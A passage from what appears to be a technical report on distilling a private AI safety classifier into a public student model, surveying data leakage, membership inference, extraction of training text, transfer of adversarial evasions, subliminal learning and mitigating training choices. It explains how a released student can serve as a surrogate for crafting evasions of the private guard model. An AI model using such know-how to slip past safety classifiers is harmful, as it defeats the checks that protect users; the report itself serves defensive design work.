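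Overlap between the teacher's and student's datasets made the leak worse. When the researchers put the duplicates back, the attack did better on the private images that had a near-copy among the student's images. A laboratory can search its public text for copies of private examples before distilling. It may find quite a few copies of jailbreaks, since people post them on public forums.

Outsiders who can tamper with the teacher's training data can also increase the leak. Earlier work had found that adding mislabelled examples to a training set makes other examples easier to detect. Jagielski and colleagues found that distillation gave no particular protection against this, because the extra exposure carried over into the teacher's answers about the student's images. A laboratory that trains on users' messages lets outsiders add text to its training data, but it normally chooses the labels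 itself, which should make such tampering harder.

### Why a student can make the leak easier to find

In principle, a student can't leak more than its teacher. Training the student is just a computation on the teacher's answers, so an attacker who had the teacher could do the same computation and learn whatever the student would have shown them. Information theory calls this the data processing inequality:

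I(D; S) ≤ I(D; T),

where I(D; S) is the information that the student S carries about the private data D, and I(D; T) is the information that the teacher T carries. It holds as long as the private data affects the student only through the teacher.

The information can still be easier to extract from the student. In the experiments on photographs, attacks on finished students worked better than attacks on the answers the students had learned from. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training fills in the gaps between those answers, so an attacker can show the student the parrot instead of combining clues from red objects.

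The inequality is also less reassuring when outsiders have never been able to query the teacher, because everything the student reveals about the private data is then new leakage.

### The case for distillation as a defence

Some researchers have recommended distillation as a way to protect training data, including Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who proposed such a defence in 2021. According to Jagielski and colleagues, this defence depends on using student examples that are sufficiently far from the private ones, and on limiting the entropy of the teacher's answers, which means favouring examples the teacher is nearly certain about. This is sensible, because if a classifier is almost sure that a comment about gardening is harmless, its answer should reveal very little about which threats it trained on.

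Part of Jagielski and colleagues' reply is that a defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had evaluated their defence with a simpler attack that compares the model's confidence with a cut-off. When Jagielski and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own student models, it did much worse than the likelihood-ratio test.

This doesn't settle how well the full defence works, because the later experiments removed duplicates but did not otherwise choose the student's images by distance or certainty. The ten images that exposed the parrot shared its colours, so a rule against similar images might have excluded some of them. Still, distillation has most clearly improved average privacy, and a laboratory that has promised privacy to every user should care more about its worst-protected message.

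### Membership tests on language models

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on language models, which are closer to modern guard models, in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. They divided 11,000 instructions and answers equally between the teacher and the student, then tried six distillation methods and seven membership attacks. None of the six methods prevented the leak. For GPT-2 models, one of the strongest attacks had an AUC of 0.98 on the teacher and about 0.68 on the largest student. Guessing gives 0.5, so the attack's advantage over guessing was a little over a third as large on the student as on the teacher.

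The leak was much smaller at low false-positive rates. Averaged over the attacks, the same student exposed 7.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 5% for guessing. An attacker testing a long list of candidate messages would mostly flag ones that were not in the teacher's training data.

Results from comparing already released models are less clear. Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, applied two or three attacks to each of 12 pairs of teachers and students and found that neither was consistently more exposed. Ten of the differences were statistically significant, and the teacher was less exposed in seven of them. These results are consistent with the data processing inequality, which concerns the best possible attack and students that never saw the private data. Cui and colleagues counted the teacher's training data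 as the student's too.

Their evidence is also weak. They chose the cut-offs between members and non-members at random, and their attacks on the language model BERT were right only 10% to 12% of the time. An attack that far below chance is probably detecting something other than membership. The BERT test took its members from books and its non-members from a set of instructions published years later.

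In the pair that Cui and colleagues examined most closely, the texts that the attack classified correctly only on the student were all members, and those it classified correctly only on the teacher were all non-members. They conclude that the teacher protects its members better. But the same result would appear if the student's cut-off simply led the attack to label more texts as members.

Other tests look for the examples used during distillation, which matters if a laboratory distils on private messages. They concern on-policy distillation, in which, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, the student writes its own responses and the teacher gives guidance along the way. Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Alignment*, reasoned that the student should move closer to the teacher on prompts that it practised on than on other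 prompts. For each prompt x they calculate

gain(x) = D(student before, teacher) − D(student after, teacher),

where D measures how far apart two models' next-word probabilities are. A large gain suggests that x was one of the prompts. Combined with four other signals, this gave AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on mathematics problems when the auditor could see the teacher's full probabilities. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 11% to 24% of the prompts. It approached guessing on tasks where practice on one prompt also taught the student how to handle the others.

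To run the test, an auditor needs the student's full next-word probabilities from before and after distillation, and the teacher's probabilities for at least the most likely words. A related public model can replace the teacher, but the results are weaker. Yang and colleagues also gave the auditor a reference set with 1,000 prompts known to come from the same training run. If a laboratory built its student on a public model, outsiders would have both versions of the student, but they would rarely know 1,000 of the prompts. The laboratory itself has everything the test requires.

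Withholding part of an example from the student doesn't reliably hide it. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) gave teachers reference answers that the students never saw, much as a laboratory might let a teacher read an expert's confidential notes on a hazardous text. An attacker who already had a question and its answer could often tell whether the teacher had used them, with an average AUC of 0.875 over 15 students. When the students returned only text, without probabilities, AUCs still ranged from 0.66 to 0.85. However, the attacker in these tests had the teacher and could use it to train comparison models, which an outsider couldn't do with a private classifier.

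### Recovering the text itself

Membership inference can only confirm a guess about what was in the training data, while verbatim recovery gets a model to reproduce training text the attacker did not already have. A classifier that can only output a score cannot reproduce text, but many guard models are language models, and anyone with the weights can use them to generate text.

A task can carry a low risk of membership inference but a high risk of memorisation. Zhang and colleagues found that membership was easiest to infer for creative writing, general questions and brainstorming, with AUCs close to 0.90. It was hardest for tasks such as classification and answering questions about a given passage, with AUCs under 0.60, yet students memorised the most text on these two tasks. A laboratory that ran only a membership test could therefore miss training text that its student can reproduce.

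Students seem to pick up little of what only their teachers have memorised. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a large teacher, a small distilled student and a small control on the same million passages of web text. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50. The teacher did so for 0.33% of passages, the control for 0.17% and the student for 0.07%. The student reproduced only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the control had not. The control had also memorised nearly everything else that the student had memorised.

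This is encouraging for a laboratory that distils on public text, since even students trained on the private passages rarely memorised the ones their teacher had. But the laboratory can lose that advantage if the teacher writes the student's training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one of their six methods leaked more than most because the teacher probably repeated some of its private sentences in the data it wrote, and the student then trained on them. This can happen when the teacher writes explanations or synthetic examples, but not when it supplies only verdicts.

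If a student trains on private examples, people who download it may be able to recover the substance of many of them. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) had an open-weight model generate a million texts from an almost empty prompt. They compared these with the 939,000 examples its developers had used to teach it to follow instructions. Many of the generated texts closely matched a real example in meaning but not word for word. In one case the model reproduced a mathematics question and its solution, changing only some of the multiple-choice options. A standard test based on matching characters would not have counted this as memorised, and the researchers estimate that such tests miss at least nine-tenths of what an attacker can extract.

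For a collection of known jailbreaks, a close paraphrase would be almost as revealing as the original. Barbero and colleagues also trained a second model on about 930,000 of the recovered texts, and it performed about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the real data. They could tell which texts matched the training data only because the developers had published it. If a laboratory kept its training data private, an outsider with its student model would see plausible examples without knowing which were real.

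Comparing a model with the public model it came from can reveal more. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents full of invented facts. By amplifying the differences between each model's word probabilities and those of its public original, they recovered specific details, such as drug names and vote counts, from at least 16 of the 20. They also kept finding a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an expert on baking in one model and on ancient concrete in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and repeatedly reused her. Synthetic training data may therefore protect users' privacy but still reveal how a laboratory made it.

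Anyone could compare gpt-oss-safeguard with gpt-oss in the same way, because both are public, but they would probably find less. The models in these experiments had learned to write the text that the researchers recovered, while training a guard model only to give the right verdict does little to make it memorise the wording of its inputs. Guard models that also learn to write out their reasoning are closer to the models in the experiments.

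A student that reproduces no training data when it is released may still reproduce some after fine-tuning. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning ChatGPT on new data made it reproduce parts of *New York Times* articles it had been trained on earlier. Anyone who downloads a student's weights could try the same thing.

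Outsiders may be able to estimate what kinds of text a model was trained on without seeing any of that text. *WARP* (2026) recovered the proportions of different domains in a model's fine-tuning data from its weights alone, in tests on small models with known mixtures. Such a method might show how much of a released classifier's training data concerned biology, for example, and so what the laboratory worried about most.

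### Differential privacy

A laboratory that wants a guarantee, and not just the failure of the attacks it has tried, can use differential privacy. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set R of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ.

Here ε limits how much one example can change the odds of any result, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. Developers usually achieve this by limiting how far each example can move the model's weights during training and then adding random noise.

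The definition puts a ceiling on every membership attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet:

true-positive rate ≤ exp(ε) · false-positive rate + δ.

If δ is ignored, an attack on a model with ε = 1 can identify at most 0.27% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With ε = 8, exp(ε) is about 2,981, so at the same false-positive rate the formula gives a limit above 100% and therefore no guarantee.

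If a laboratory trains its teacher with differential privacy and distils it on public text, the student has the same privacy guarantee, because its training uses only that text and the teacher's answers. The laboratory could train a separate teacher for this purpose and leave its working classifier unchanged.

Differential privacy can greatly reduce the student's performance. Lu and colleagues trained students in three ways: updating all the weights, updating only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and using LoRA with differential privacy at ε of about 8. The table shows how much each student improved over the starting model on a public benchmark, and the AUC of the membership attack.

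| Training method | Mathematics | Medical questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | +5.00 points, AUC 0.92 | +3.98 points, AUC 0.97 | +0.57 points, AUC 0.85 |
| LoRA | +2.50 points, AUC 0.65 | +2.46 points, AUC 0.79 | +0.14 points, AUC 0.66 |
| LoRA with differential privacy | +1.67 points, AUC 0.49 | +0.04 points, AUC 0.50 | +0.07 points, AUC 0.51 |

Differential privacy reduced this attack to guesswork, which is far more protection than ε = 8 guarantees, though a stronger attack might do better. Differential privacy also erased much of what the students had gained from training, and nearly all of it on medical questions. A safety classifier's performance would probably fall most in its rarest categories, where the noise can obscure the few training examples.

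Differential privacy normally protects one example at a time. If 50 of a user's messages ended up in the training data, the limit on that person's privacy loss is 50ε, which is useless unless ε is tiny. A laboratory can instead protect everything from one user as a unit, but it then has to add more noise. Differential privacy can't hide that the laboratory knows about a common type of attack, because the training data may contain hundreds of examples and the classifier is trained to learn what they have in common.

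### Noisy votes from many teachers

PATE, which Papernot and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds differential privacy into distillation. The laboratory divides its private data into, say, 100 separate parts and trains one teacher on each. The teachers vote on whether to flag each public text. The laboratory adds random noise to the vote counts and gives the student only the winning label. Jagielski and colleagues note that these noisy votes can give the student a provable privacy guarantee that ordinary distillation lacks.

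Suppose 80 teachers vote to flag a comment and 20 vote to pass it. Each private message is in only one teacher's data, so removing it can change at most one vote, and the count might become 79 to 21. If the noise is typically about five votes, nobody can tell from the winning label whether that message was in the data.

When the vote is 51 to 49, the noise will often reverse the result. The student therefore gets its least reliable labels on borderline texts, where a moderator most needs a good classifier. Each answer also weakens the privacy guarantee, so the laboratory can label only a limited amount of public text for a given ε. Each teacher also learns from only a small share of the data. A laboratory with 5,000 examples of dangerous biology questions would have 50 for each of its 100 teachers, and these teachers might be much weaker than the classifier the laboratory uses itself.

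### Private data and public blind spots

Differential privacy and PATE limit how much removing one training example can change the student. They don't limit how much the student helps people evade its teacher, because the teacher's decision boundary usually depends on thousands of examples together.

Suppose the teacher is a handwritten classifier that flags every message containing the word "bomb". No private data went into it, so it satisfies the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0. A student that copied it perfectly would expose nobody's messages, but anyone who studied the student would soon discover that the teacher doesn't flag the word "explosive".

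PATE can pass on blind spots especially reliably when all the teachers share them. If none of the 100 teachers was trained on enough Yoruba to recognise a threat in it, they will all vote to label such a threat safe. Noise of about five votes will almost never overturn a vote of 100 to 0, so the student will learn the mistake from consistent labels.

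## Which training choices make a student reveal less?

A laboratory has to change something else about the student's training, such as the labels or the starting model, to pass on fewer of the teacher's blind spots. Researchers have tested many of these choices, but mostly on image classifiers and chatbots, and most experiments measured only one kind of leak.

### The distillation loss

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss. In the usual form of distillation, the loss is a weighted sum of two terms:

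loss = α · T² · D(q_T, p_T) + (1 − α) · C(y, p).

The first term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, to compare the teacher's probabilities q_T with the student's probabilities p_T, both softened at a temperature T. D is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart. The second term is the cross-entropy, C(y, p) = −ln p(y), which compares the student's ordinary probabilities p with the true label y, usually provided by a person. It is small when the student gives the true label a high probability. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts. Multiplying the teacher's term by T² keeps it from shrinking as the temperature rises.

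For a classifier that either flags a text or passes it, softening means dividing the raw score z by T before converting it to a probability:

q_T = 1 / (1 + exp(−z/T)).

Suppose a teacher gives three comments scores of 0.86, 0.99 and 0.9999, which correspond to raw scores of 1.8, 4.6 and 9.2. The student could learn from any of these labels:

| Label | First comment | Second comment | Third comment |
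|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Soft label, T = 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soft label, T = 1 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| Soft label, T = 4 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.91 |

The ordinary scores separate the first comment from the other two, but the second and third comments score almost the same, even though the third has twice the raw score of the second. The difference between those two is obvious at T = 4. At T = 0.1, all three labels round to 1, so a very low temperature in effect turns soft labels into hard ones.

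The weight α matters most when the teacher is wrong. Suppose a moderator marked the first comment as allowed. At T = 1, the loss for this comment is lowest when the student's score is 0.86α. A student flexible enough to fit every example would reach that score, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would repeat the teacher's mistake whenever α was above 0.58. For example, it would score the comment 0.77 and flag it if α were 0.9, but score it 0.43 and allow it if α were 0.5.

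### Hard labels and soft labels

Soft labels show the student more of the teacher's decision boundary than verdicts alone do. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, prove this for linear classifiers. If the teacher has m weights and a constant, a student that matches its raw scores on m + 1 independent examples must have the same weights, whereas many different students could match its verdicts on those examples. An outsider copying a linear classifier through an interface solves the same equations to match its scores.

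But hard labels can make a student copy more of the teacher's mistakes, because they omit the teacher's uncertainty. A moderator's label outweighs an uncertain score more easily than a hard label. If the teacher had given only a hard label for the allowed comment, the student's best score would have been α instead of 0.86α, and it would have copied the mistake at any α above 0.5. The difference is larger for a false positive that the teacher scored at only 0.6, which the student would copy at any α above 0.5 with hard labels but only above 0.83 with soft ones.

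Borkar and colleagues found a similar drawback when they compared two ways of distilling language models. One student learned from the teacher's full probabilities. The other learned from text that the teacher wrote after reading the first 50 tokens of each training passage. Both students could reproduce about 0.07% of the passages, but the student trained on the teacher's text reproduced 50 passages that the teacher had memorised and an undistilled control model had not, compared with 18 for the other student. The same risk applies to a guard model that learns from its teacher's written explanations, but not to one that learns only from verdicts.

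The usefulness a laboratory loses by using hard labels depends on the teacher. Soft labels halved the errors of Hinton and colleagues' small digit network, but they made almost no difference to Ullah and Khojasteh's copies of a ten-class model that gave nearly all the probability to one class for most inputs. None of these studies compared how well evasions transfer from students trained on hard labels and students trained on soft labels.

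### Temperature

In Jagielski and colleagues' membership experiments on photographs, lowering the temperature from 4 to 0.1 reduced the attack's true positives about fourfold at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. The students' accuracy hardly changed. The attack probably weakened because a low temperature shrinks the teacher's smaller probabilities, such as the slight "bird" score that exposed the parrot.

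A fourfold reduction is useful but doesn't stop the attack. If an attack identified eight members in 1,000 at the higher temperature, it would still identify two at the lower one, twice as many as guessing would. The protection also depends on keeping the teacher's labels private. Anyone who obtained the softened labels could undo the softening by multiplying the raw scores by T.

Other researchers have found that higher temperatures are safer. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reported this for their defence, though Jagielski and colleagues suspect the real cause was a loss of accuracy at temperatures of up to 10. Borkar and colleagues found that students reproduced fewer training passages word for word as the temperature rose. This can be true alongside the membership result because a membership attack can use small differences in confidence, while reproducing a passage requires the student to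 rank the right word first 50 times in a row. Softer labels make the student less certain of each word.

For a student that returns only a score, the membership result is more relevant, and it supports using a low temperature. For a guard model that writes explanations, a laboratory would have to test both. The effect of temperature on evasions is unknown, though in the two-class example temperature doesn't move the boundary, since z/T is positive whenever z is.

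### How much weight to give the teacher

Jagielski and colleagues also varied α and found that more weight on the teacher's term slightly helped the membership attack. They tested this only in self-distillation, where the teacher and student train on the same private examples, and they suggest that the teacher's labels reinforce what it has already memorised. If the student trains on public text instead, human labels for that text carry no information about the teacher's private data. A lower α should therefore reduce the leak there too, but they did not test this.

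There is better evidence that the weight affects which habits the student picks up. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher to recognise objects by shape instead of texture. When shape and texture indicated different objects, about 81% of the teacher's correct decisions matched the shape, compared with 21% for an ordinary small network. Students distilled from this teacher relied on shape more than the ordinary network did, even though they saw only normal photographs. The effect was stronger when the teacher's term had more weight.

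A student can reveal something about its teacher even when distillation hasn't made it more accurate, so a laboratory can't use accuracy to judge how much the student has copied. Ojha and colleagues distilled several students that were no more accurate than a network trained without a teacher, all at around 70%. Images made to fool the teacher still fooled the distilled students more often than they fooled that network.

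### Matching hidden layers

Some distillation methods also train the student to match the teacher's internal activations. The student's hidden layers are usually a different size from the teacher's, so a small extra component converts between them. The laboratory can discard that component after training.

Ojha and colleagues used CIFAR-100 photographs to test how this affects the weaknesses a student shares with its teacher. They altered images until the teacher was fooled, then tried those images on three versions of each student. The table shows how many also fooled the student.

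| Teacher and student | No teacher | Soft labels | Hidden-layer matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet 40-2 and ShuffleNetV1 | 31.2% | 48.6% | 62.6% |
| VGG-13 and VGG-8 | 42.4% | 51.9% | 49.8% |
| ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2 | 36.6% | 43.3% | 43.9% |

Distillation increased the shared weaknesses in all three pairs. Matching hidden layers increased them much further in the first pair but had nearly the same effect as soft labels in the other two. In a separate ImageNet test, images made to fool an unrelated network fooled distilled and undistilled students about equally. The distilled students had apparently picked up their own teachers' weaknesses rather than become easier to fool in general.

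The experiment started from the teacher, whereas an attack on the teacher would start from the student. The angle between the two models' gradients is the same in both directions, so the results are relevant, but the success rates could differ because one model may be easier to fool.

Hidden-layer matching can also bring the student's decision boundaries closer to the teacher's on kinds of input that the student never saw. Ojha and colleagues trained a teacher on plain and coloured digits, then distilled it using only the plain ones. On coloured digits, the overlap between the teacher's and student's decisions was 0.42 for a student trained without the teacher, 0.67 with soft labels and 0.80 with hidden-layer matching. The student also got better at coloured digits, which is good for users, but in a safety classifier the same effect could pass on how the teacher treats a topic that the laboratory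 had left out.

When the students matched a middle layer, they learned little of a teacher's ability to ignore changes in colour, and they learned more as Ojha and colleagues chose layers closer to the output. The researchers did not test membership inference. A laboratory worried about evasions has some reason to avoid hidden-layer matching unless it clearly improves the student.

### Label smoothing

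Label smoothing softens labels without using a teacher. If it moves 0.1 of the probability to the other class, a "flag" label becomes 0.9 for flag and 0.1 for pass. Every flagged example gets the same label, so the labels contain no information about which ones a private classifier found difficult.

Softened labels can improve a student's accuracy even when no teacher produced them. In one of Ojha and colleagues' tests, an ordinary student was 70.0% accurate on ImageNet and a distilled student 71.1%. A student trained on artificial soft labels, made by adding random noise to the true ones, reached 70.5%. Its gain over the ordinary student was almost half that of the distilled student, but it learned little of the teacher's ability to ignore colour.

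Label smoothing also seems to make a model a worse surrogate for attacking other models. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers, altered images to fool them, and tested those images on four other models. With ordinary training and changes of up to 8 units out of 255 per pixel, the images fooled the other models 71% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. With label smoothing of 0.1, they did so 45% to 62% of the time. The images transferred less often in every test of label smoothing they reported.

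They explain transfer by two properties of the surrogate, gradient similarity and smoothness. Gradient similarity is the cosine from the linear example. A surrogate is smooth if its gradient varies little from one input to the next, so a change that works on the surrogate keeps working over longer distances. Label smoothing made the models smoother, which should help an attacker, but it reduced gradient similarity so much that transfer fell.

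Other methods that alter the labels reduced transfer even more. Pasting part of one photograph into another, and mixing the two labels in proportion, cut transfer to between 16% and 23% at the strongest setting. Zhang and colleagues note that the methods giving the best accuracy on new images gave attackers the worst surrogates.

These surrogates were trained without a teacher, so the results may not hold for distilled students. A student that learns from both smoothed human labels and a teacher's scores might still copy the teacher's gradients through the scores. Smoothing also keeps the student's scores away from 0 and 1, so an operator that needs very few false positives would have to find a new threshold. Because the weights are public, an attacker could also retrain the student to remove some of smoothing's effect.

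### Hardening the student

The people who download a safety classifier will face attacks of their own, so they'd like it to be difficult to fool. The standard way to achieve this is adversarial training. At each step, the developer looks for the small change δ that most increases the student's loss L on an example, then trains the student to get the altered example right:

minimise over the weights: average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with δ no larger than ε.

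A larger ε makes the student resist larger changes, often at some cost to its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) found in *Defense That Attacks* that hardened models are better surrogates. They hardened 36 image classifiers, then used eight small models, four hardened and four ordinary, to alter 2,000 photographs, which they tested on 16 larger models. The table shows the larger models' accuracy on the altered photographs, so lower figures mean more successful attacks.

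| Model used to alter the images | Accuracy of hardened targets | Accuracy of ordinary targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

These figures count every error, including any that the targets would have made on the original photographs, so comparing surrogates within a column is safer than comparing columns. Using a hardened surrogate lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points against ordinary targets and by 35 points against hardened ones. Hardening the student is therefore riskiest for a laboratory that has also hardened its private classifier.

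Zhang and colleagues found that mild adversarial training (with a small ε) makes a model a better surrogate, but strong adversarial training (with a large ε) makes it a worse one. A small ε quickly makes the model smoother while its gradients stay similar to the target's. As ε grows, the model gains little more smoothness, but its gradients keep moving away from those of ordinary models. In one of their tests, adversarial training raised the share of altered images that fooled a target from 18% to 59%. In another, with a different target and set of images, it made almost no difference.

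The targets in those tests had ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues also found that the gradients of adversarially trained models align particularly well with those of models trained by other methods that penalise sensitivity to the input. That may help explain why Awad and colleagues' hardened models were so effective against one another. If so, strongly hardening the student won't necessarily protect a teacher that is also hardened.

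Distillation can make the two models even more alike. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) describes training a student to match a hardened teacher's answers even when someone alters the student's inputs. This student was more robust than one trained with ordinary distillation, and its decision boundary closely followed the teacher's. This helps users, but it also lets an attacker learn more about the private classifier by studying the student.

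### When a robust teacher is the wrong teacher

A hardened teacher doesn't always produce a hardened student, though. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, traced the problem to training examples that a small model can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 copies of each of several networks, using six methods, and looked for images that all 60 got wrong. In the CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, they found 8,979 such images for MobileNet-V2, a small network, and 1,559 for a much larger one.

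A larger teacher may classify many of these images confidently, using features that the student can't represent. The student can then match the teacher only by memorising accidental details of each image. In a simplified two-layer network, Lee and Chung proved that this memorisation leaves the student's error under attack at about one half or higher, even though the student has learned the useful features. If the teacher is uncertain about the difficult examples, the student doesn't need to memorise them and this error approaches zero.

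Lee and Chung's experiments supported the theory. They compared two teachers with different entropy on the difficult images. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, and with ten classes it can be at most 2.30. They distilled each teacher using five methods. Under a strong attack, students of the confident teacher (entropy 0.06) were right on 40.7% of images, compared with 50.6% for students of the uncertain teacher (entropy 1.88). The two groups were almost equally accurate on unaltered images.

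A laboratory's strongest private classifier may be a poor teacher for a hardened student, because it is likely to be confident about subtle cases that a small student can't handle. A separate, less confident teacher could produce a more robust student with fewer links to the private classifier, which may help protect that classifier. The student might also memorise fewer of its own training examples, which should make membership inference harder, but Lee and Chung did not test this.

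Their method still leaves some conflict between protecting users and protecting the teacher. Suppose 1 in 7 of the altered messages that fool an ordinary student also fool the teacher, but hardening the student raises this to 1 in 2. An attacker then has to search longer offline to fool the student, but needs only about two attempts on the teacher instead of seven.

None of these hardening experiments used text, and the right amount of adversarial training may be quite different for text, where inputs change by whole words.

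### Learning without a teacher

The most direct way to keep the teacher's mistakes out of a student is to train the student only on human labels, by setting α to zero. If the laboratory also uses examples that aren't in the teacher's private data, the student can't expose that data, because none of it affects the student's training.

The student will still share some weaknesses with the private classifier. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, 31% to 42% of the images that fooled the teachers also fooled students that had never learned from those teachers. Using different experts to label the student's examples might reduce the overlap.

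Human labels can also protect users from the teacher's biases. Ojha and colleagues trained a student to classify the gender of faces, and it was about equally accurate across racial groups. They then distilled it, using the same training images, from a teacher that was more accurate overall but worse on one group. The student's average accuracy rose, but it improved less on that group than on the others. A comment classifier could similarly become more accurate on average while learning a teacher's prejudice against one dialect.

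The drawback is the cost of collecting and labelling enough examples, especially of the worst harms. A laboratory could use human labels for the sensitive categories and a teacher for the others, but this works only if the teacher's scores for ordinary content reveal nothing about the sensitive categories. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that such scores can sometimes reveal information about them.

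### Starting from the same base model

Developers usually build guard models by training an existing language model, called the base model, a little further. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can pick up traits from its teacher's outputs even when the outputs have nothing to do with those traits, which they named subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises their explanation that when a student starts with the same weights as its teacher, training tends to move its weights in the same direction as the teacher's.

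A short calculation shows why. Suppose both models start with the same weights and the teacher's extra training changes them by a small amount Δ. For any input, let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the weights. The teacher's score then differs from the student's by about g·Δ. If the student takes one small step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by η(g·Δ)g. Multiplying this step by the teacher's change gives

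(student's step) · Δ = η(g·Δ)²,

which is never negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input was about. A student with different starting weights has different gradients, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

The effect can be large. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened a chatbot's tendency to refuse harmful requests. They then trained a copy of the original chatbot on the weakened version's answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. A control student learned from the original's answers to the same prompts. They measured how much of the change the student inherited:

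transfer ratio = (student's rate − control's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − original's rate),

where each rate is the share of 100 harmful requests that the model answered. For Qwen2.5, the strongest weakening raised the teacher's rate from 4% to 92%. The student's rate was 60% and the control's 6%, so the ratio was 54/88, or 0.61. For Llama-2, the student inherited almost nothing until the teacher was answering more than 45% of harmful requests, and the ratio reached 0.25 to 0.32 after that. (This ratio is different from the transfer rate for adversarial examples.)

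Skills can pass to a student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers taught a model to count letters, then trained a copy of the original model on its answers to unrelated instructions. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 percentage points. A student built on a different base model was right 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for its control.

Researchers disagree about whether giving the student a different base model from the teacher's prevents the effect completely. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences did not pass between the OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. But *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a weak effect from Qwen to Llama. A Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. After training on them, students built on Qwen named the cat in 57%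 to 80% of answers, while a student built on Llama did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* finds that the teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture.

A different base model therefore usually weakens subliminal learning a great deal but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it. All of these students learned from long outputs, and a teacher that gives only one score per message might pass on much less. Still, a laboratory that builds both classifiers on the same base can't assume that scores on forum insults reveal nothing about how the teacher handles messages about biology.

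Building the student on a base model from a different family than the teacher's may also reduce other kinds of leak. When Ojha and colleagues distilled a vision transformer into a convolutional network, the student became no more vulnerable to adversarial images made to fool the teacher. Borkar and colleagues trained models from three families on the same web text and found no overlap between the passages that different families memorised. Using a different family may require the laboratory to accept a weaker base model or spend more on training. A smaller model from the teacher's own family is convenient but probably reduces these leaks less.

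### Choosing the student's training text

Training the student on public text keeps private examples away from it, but doesn't prevent subliminal learning, which harmless prompts were enough to cause in König and colleagues' experiments. Stanton and colleagues' results suggest that public text may also teach the student more of the teacher's mistakes.

If a laboratory has to use private text, it can remove the passages the student is most likely to memorise. Borkar and colleagues predicted these before distillation from how easily a passage compressed and how predictable it was to the teacher. In their tests, this method identified every passage the student would memorise and wrongly flagged about one in 500 of the others. When they removed the 706 passages a student had memorised and trained the student again, it memorised only four new ones.

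The laboratory also has to check the text given to the teacher during labelling, because confidential notes can leave traces in the student that a simple test misses. On one of Lu and colleagues' mathematics student models, an attack that used only the student's loss on the confidential answer had an AUC of 0.516, barely better than guessing, although their own attack did better.

### The choices compared

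The table compares each choice with ordinary distillation from soft labels at T = 1, using the teacher's base model. "Unknown" means none of the experiments above measured the effect.

| Choice | Boundary and errors | Evasions that transfer | Training data | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | Less detail about the boundary, but more copying of borderline mistakes | Unknown | Probably harder membership inference, but more memorised text if the teacher writes the training data | Lower, unless the teacher is nearly certain of most answers |
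| Lower temperature | Same boundary in the two-class example; otherwise unknown | Unknown | Harder membership inference, but possibly more memorised text | Little change on photographs between 0.1 and 4 |
| Less weight on the teacher | Fewer copied habits and mistakes | Probably less transfer | Slightly harder membership inference when both models share data | Depends on good human labels |
| Adding hidden-layer matching | Closer boundary on unfamiliar digits | Much more shared weakness in one pair of three, about the same in the others | Unknown | Can improve results on unfamiliar inputs |
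| Adding label smoothing | Unknown | Less transfer between image classifiers; unknown for distilled students | Unknown | Possible small gain in accuracy, but less extreme scores |
| Adding adversarial training | Closer boundary when a hardened teacher guides it | More transfer if mild or if the teacher is also hardened; less if strong and the teacher is not | Unknown | More resistant to attack, if the teacher suits the student |
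| Human labels only | Least copying, though common mistakes remain | Less transfer, but not none | No leak from the teacher's data if the examples are separate | Expensive, and weakest where examples are scarce |
| Different base model | Much less subliminal learning in most tests | Probably less transfer | Different passages memorised; effect on membership inference unknown | May require a weaker base or more training |
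| Public training text | Possibly more copied mistakes | Unknown | Less exposure of private examples, but not none | May lack examples of rare harms |

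## Can the private classifier be built to fail differently from the public one?

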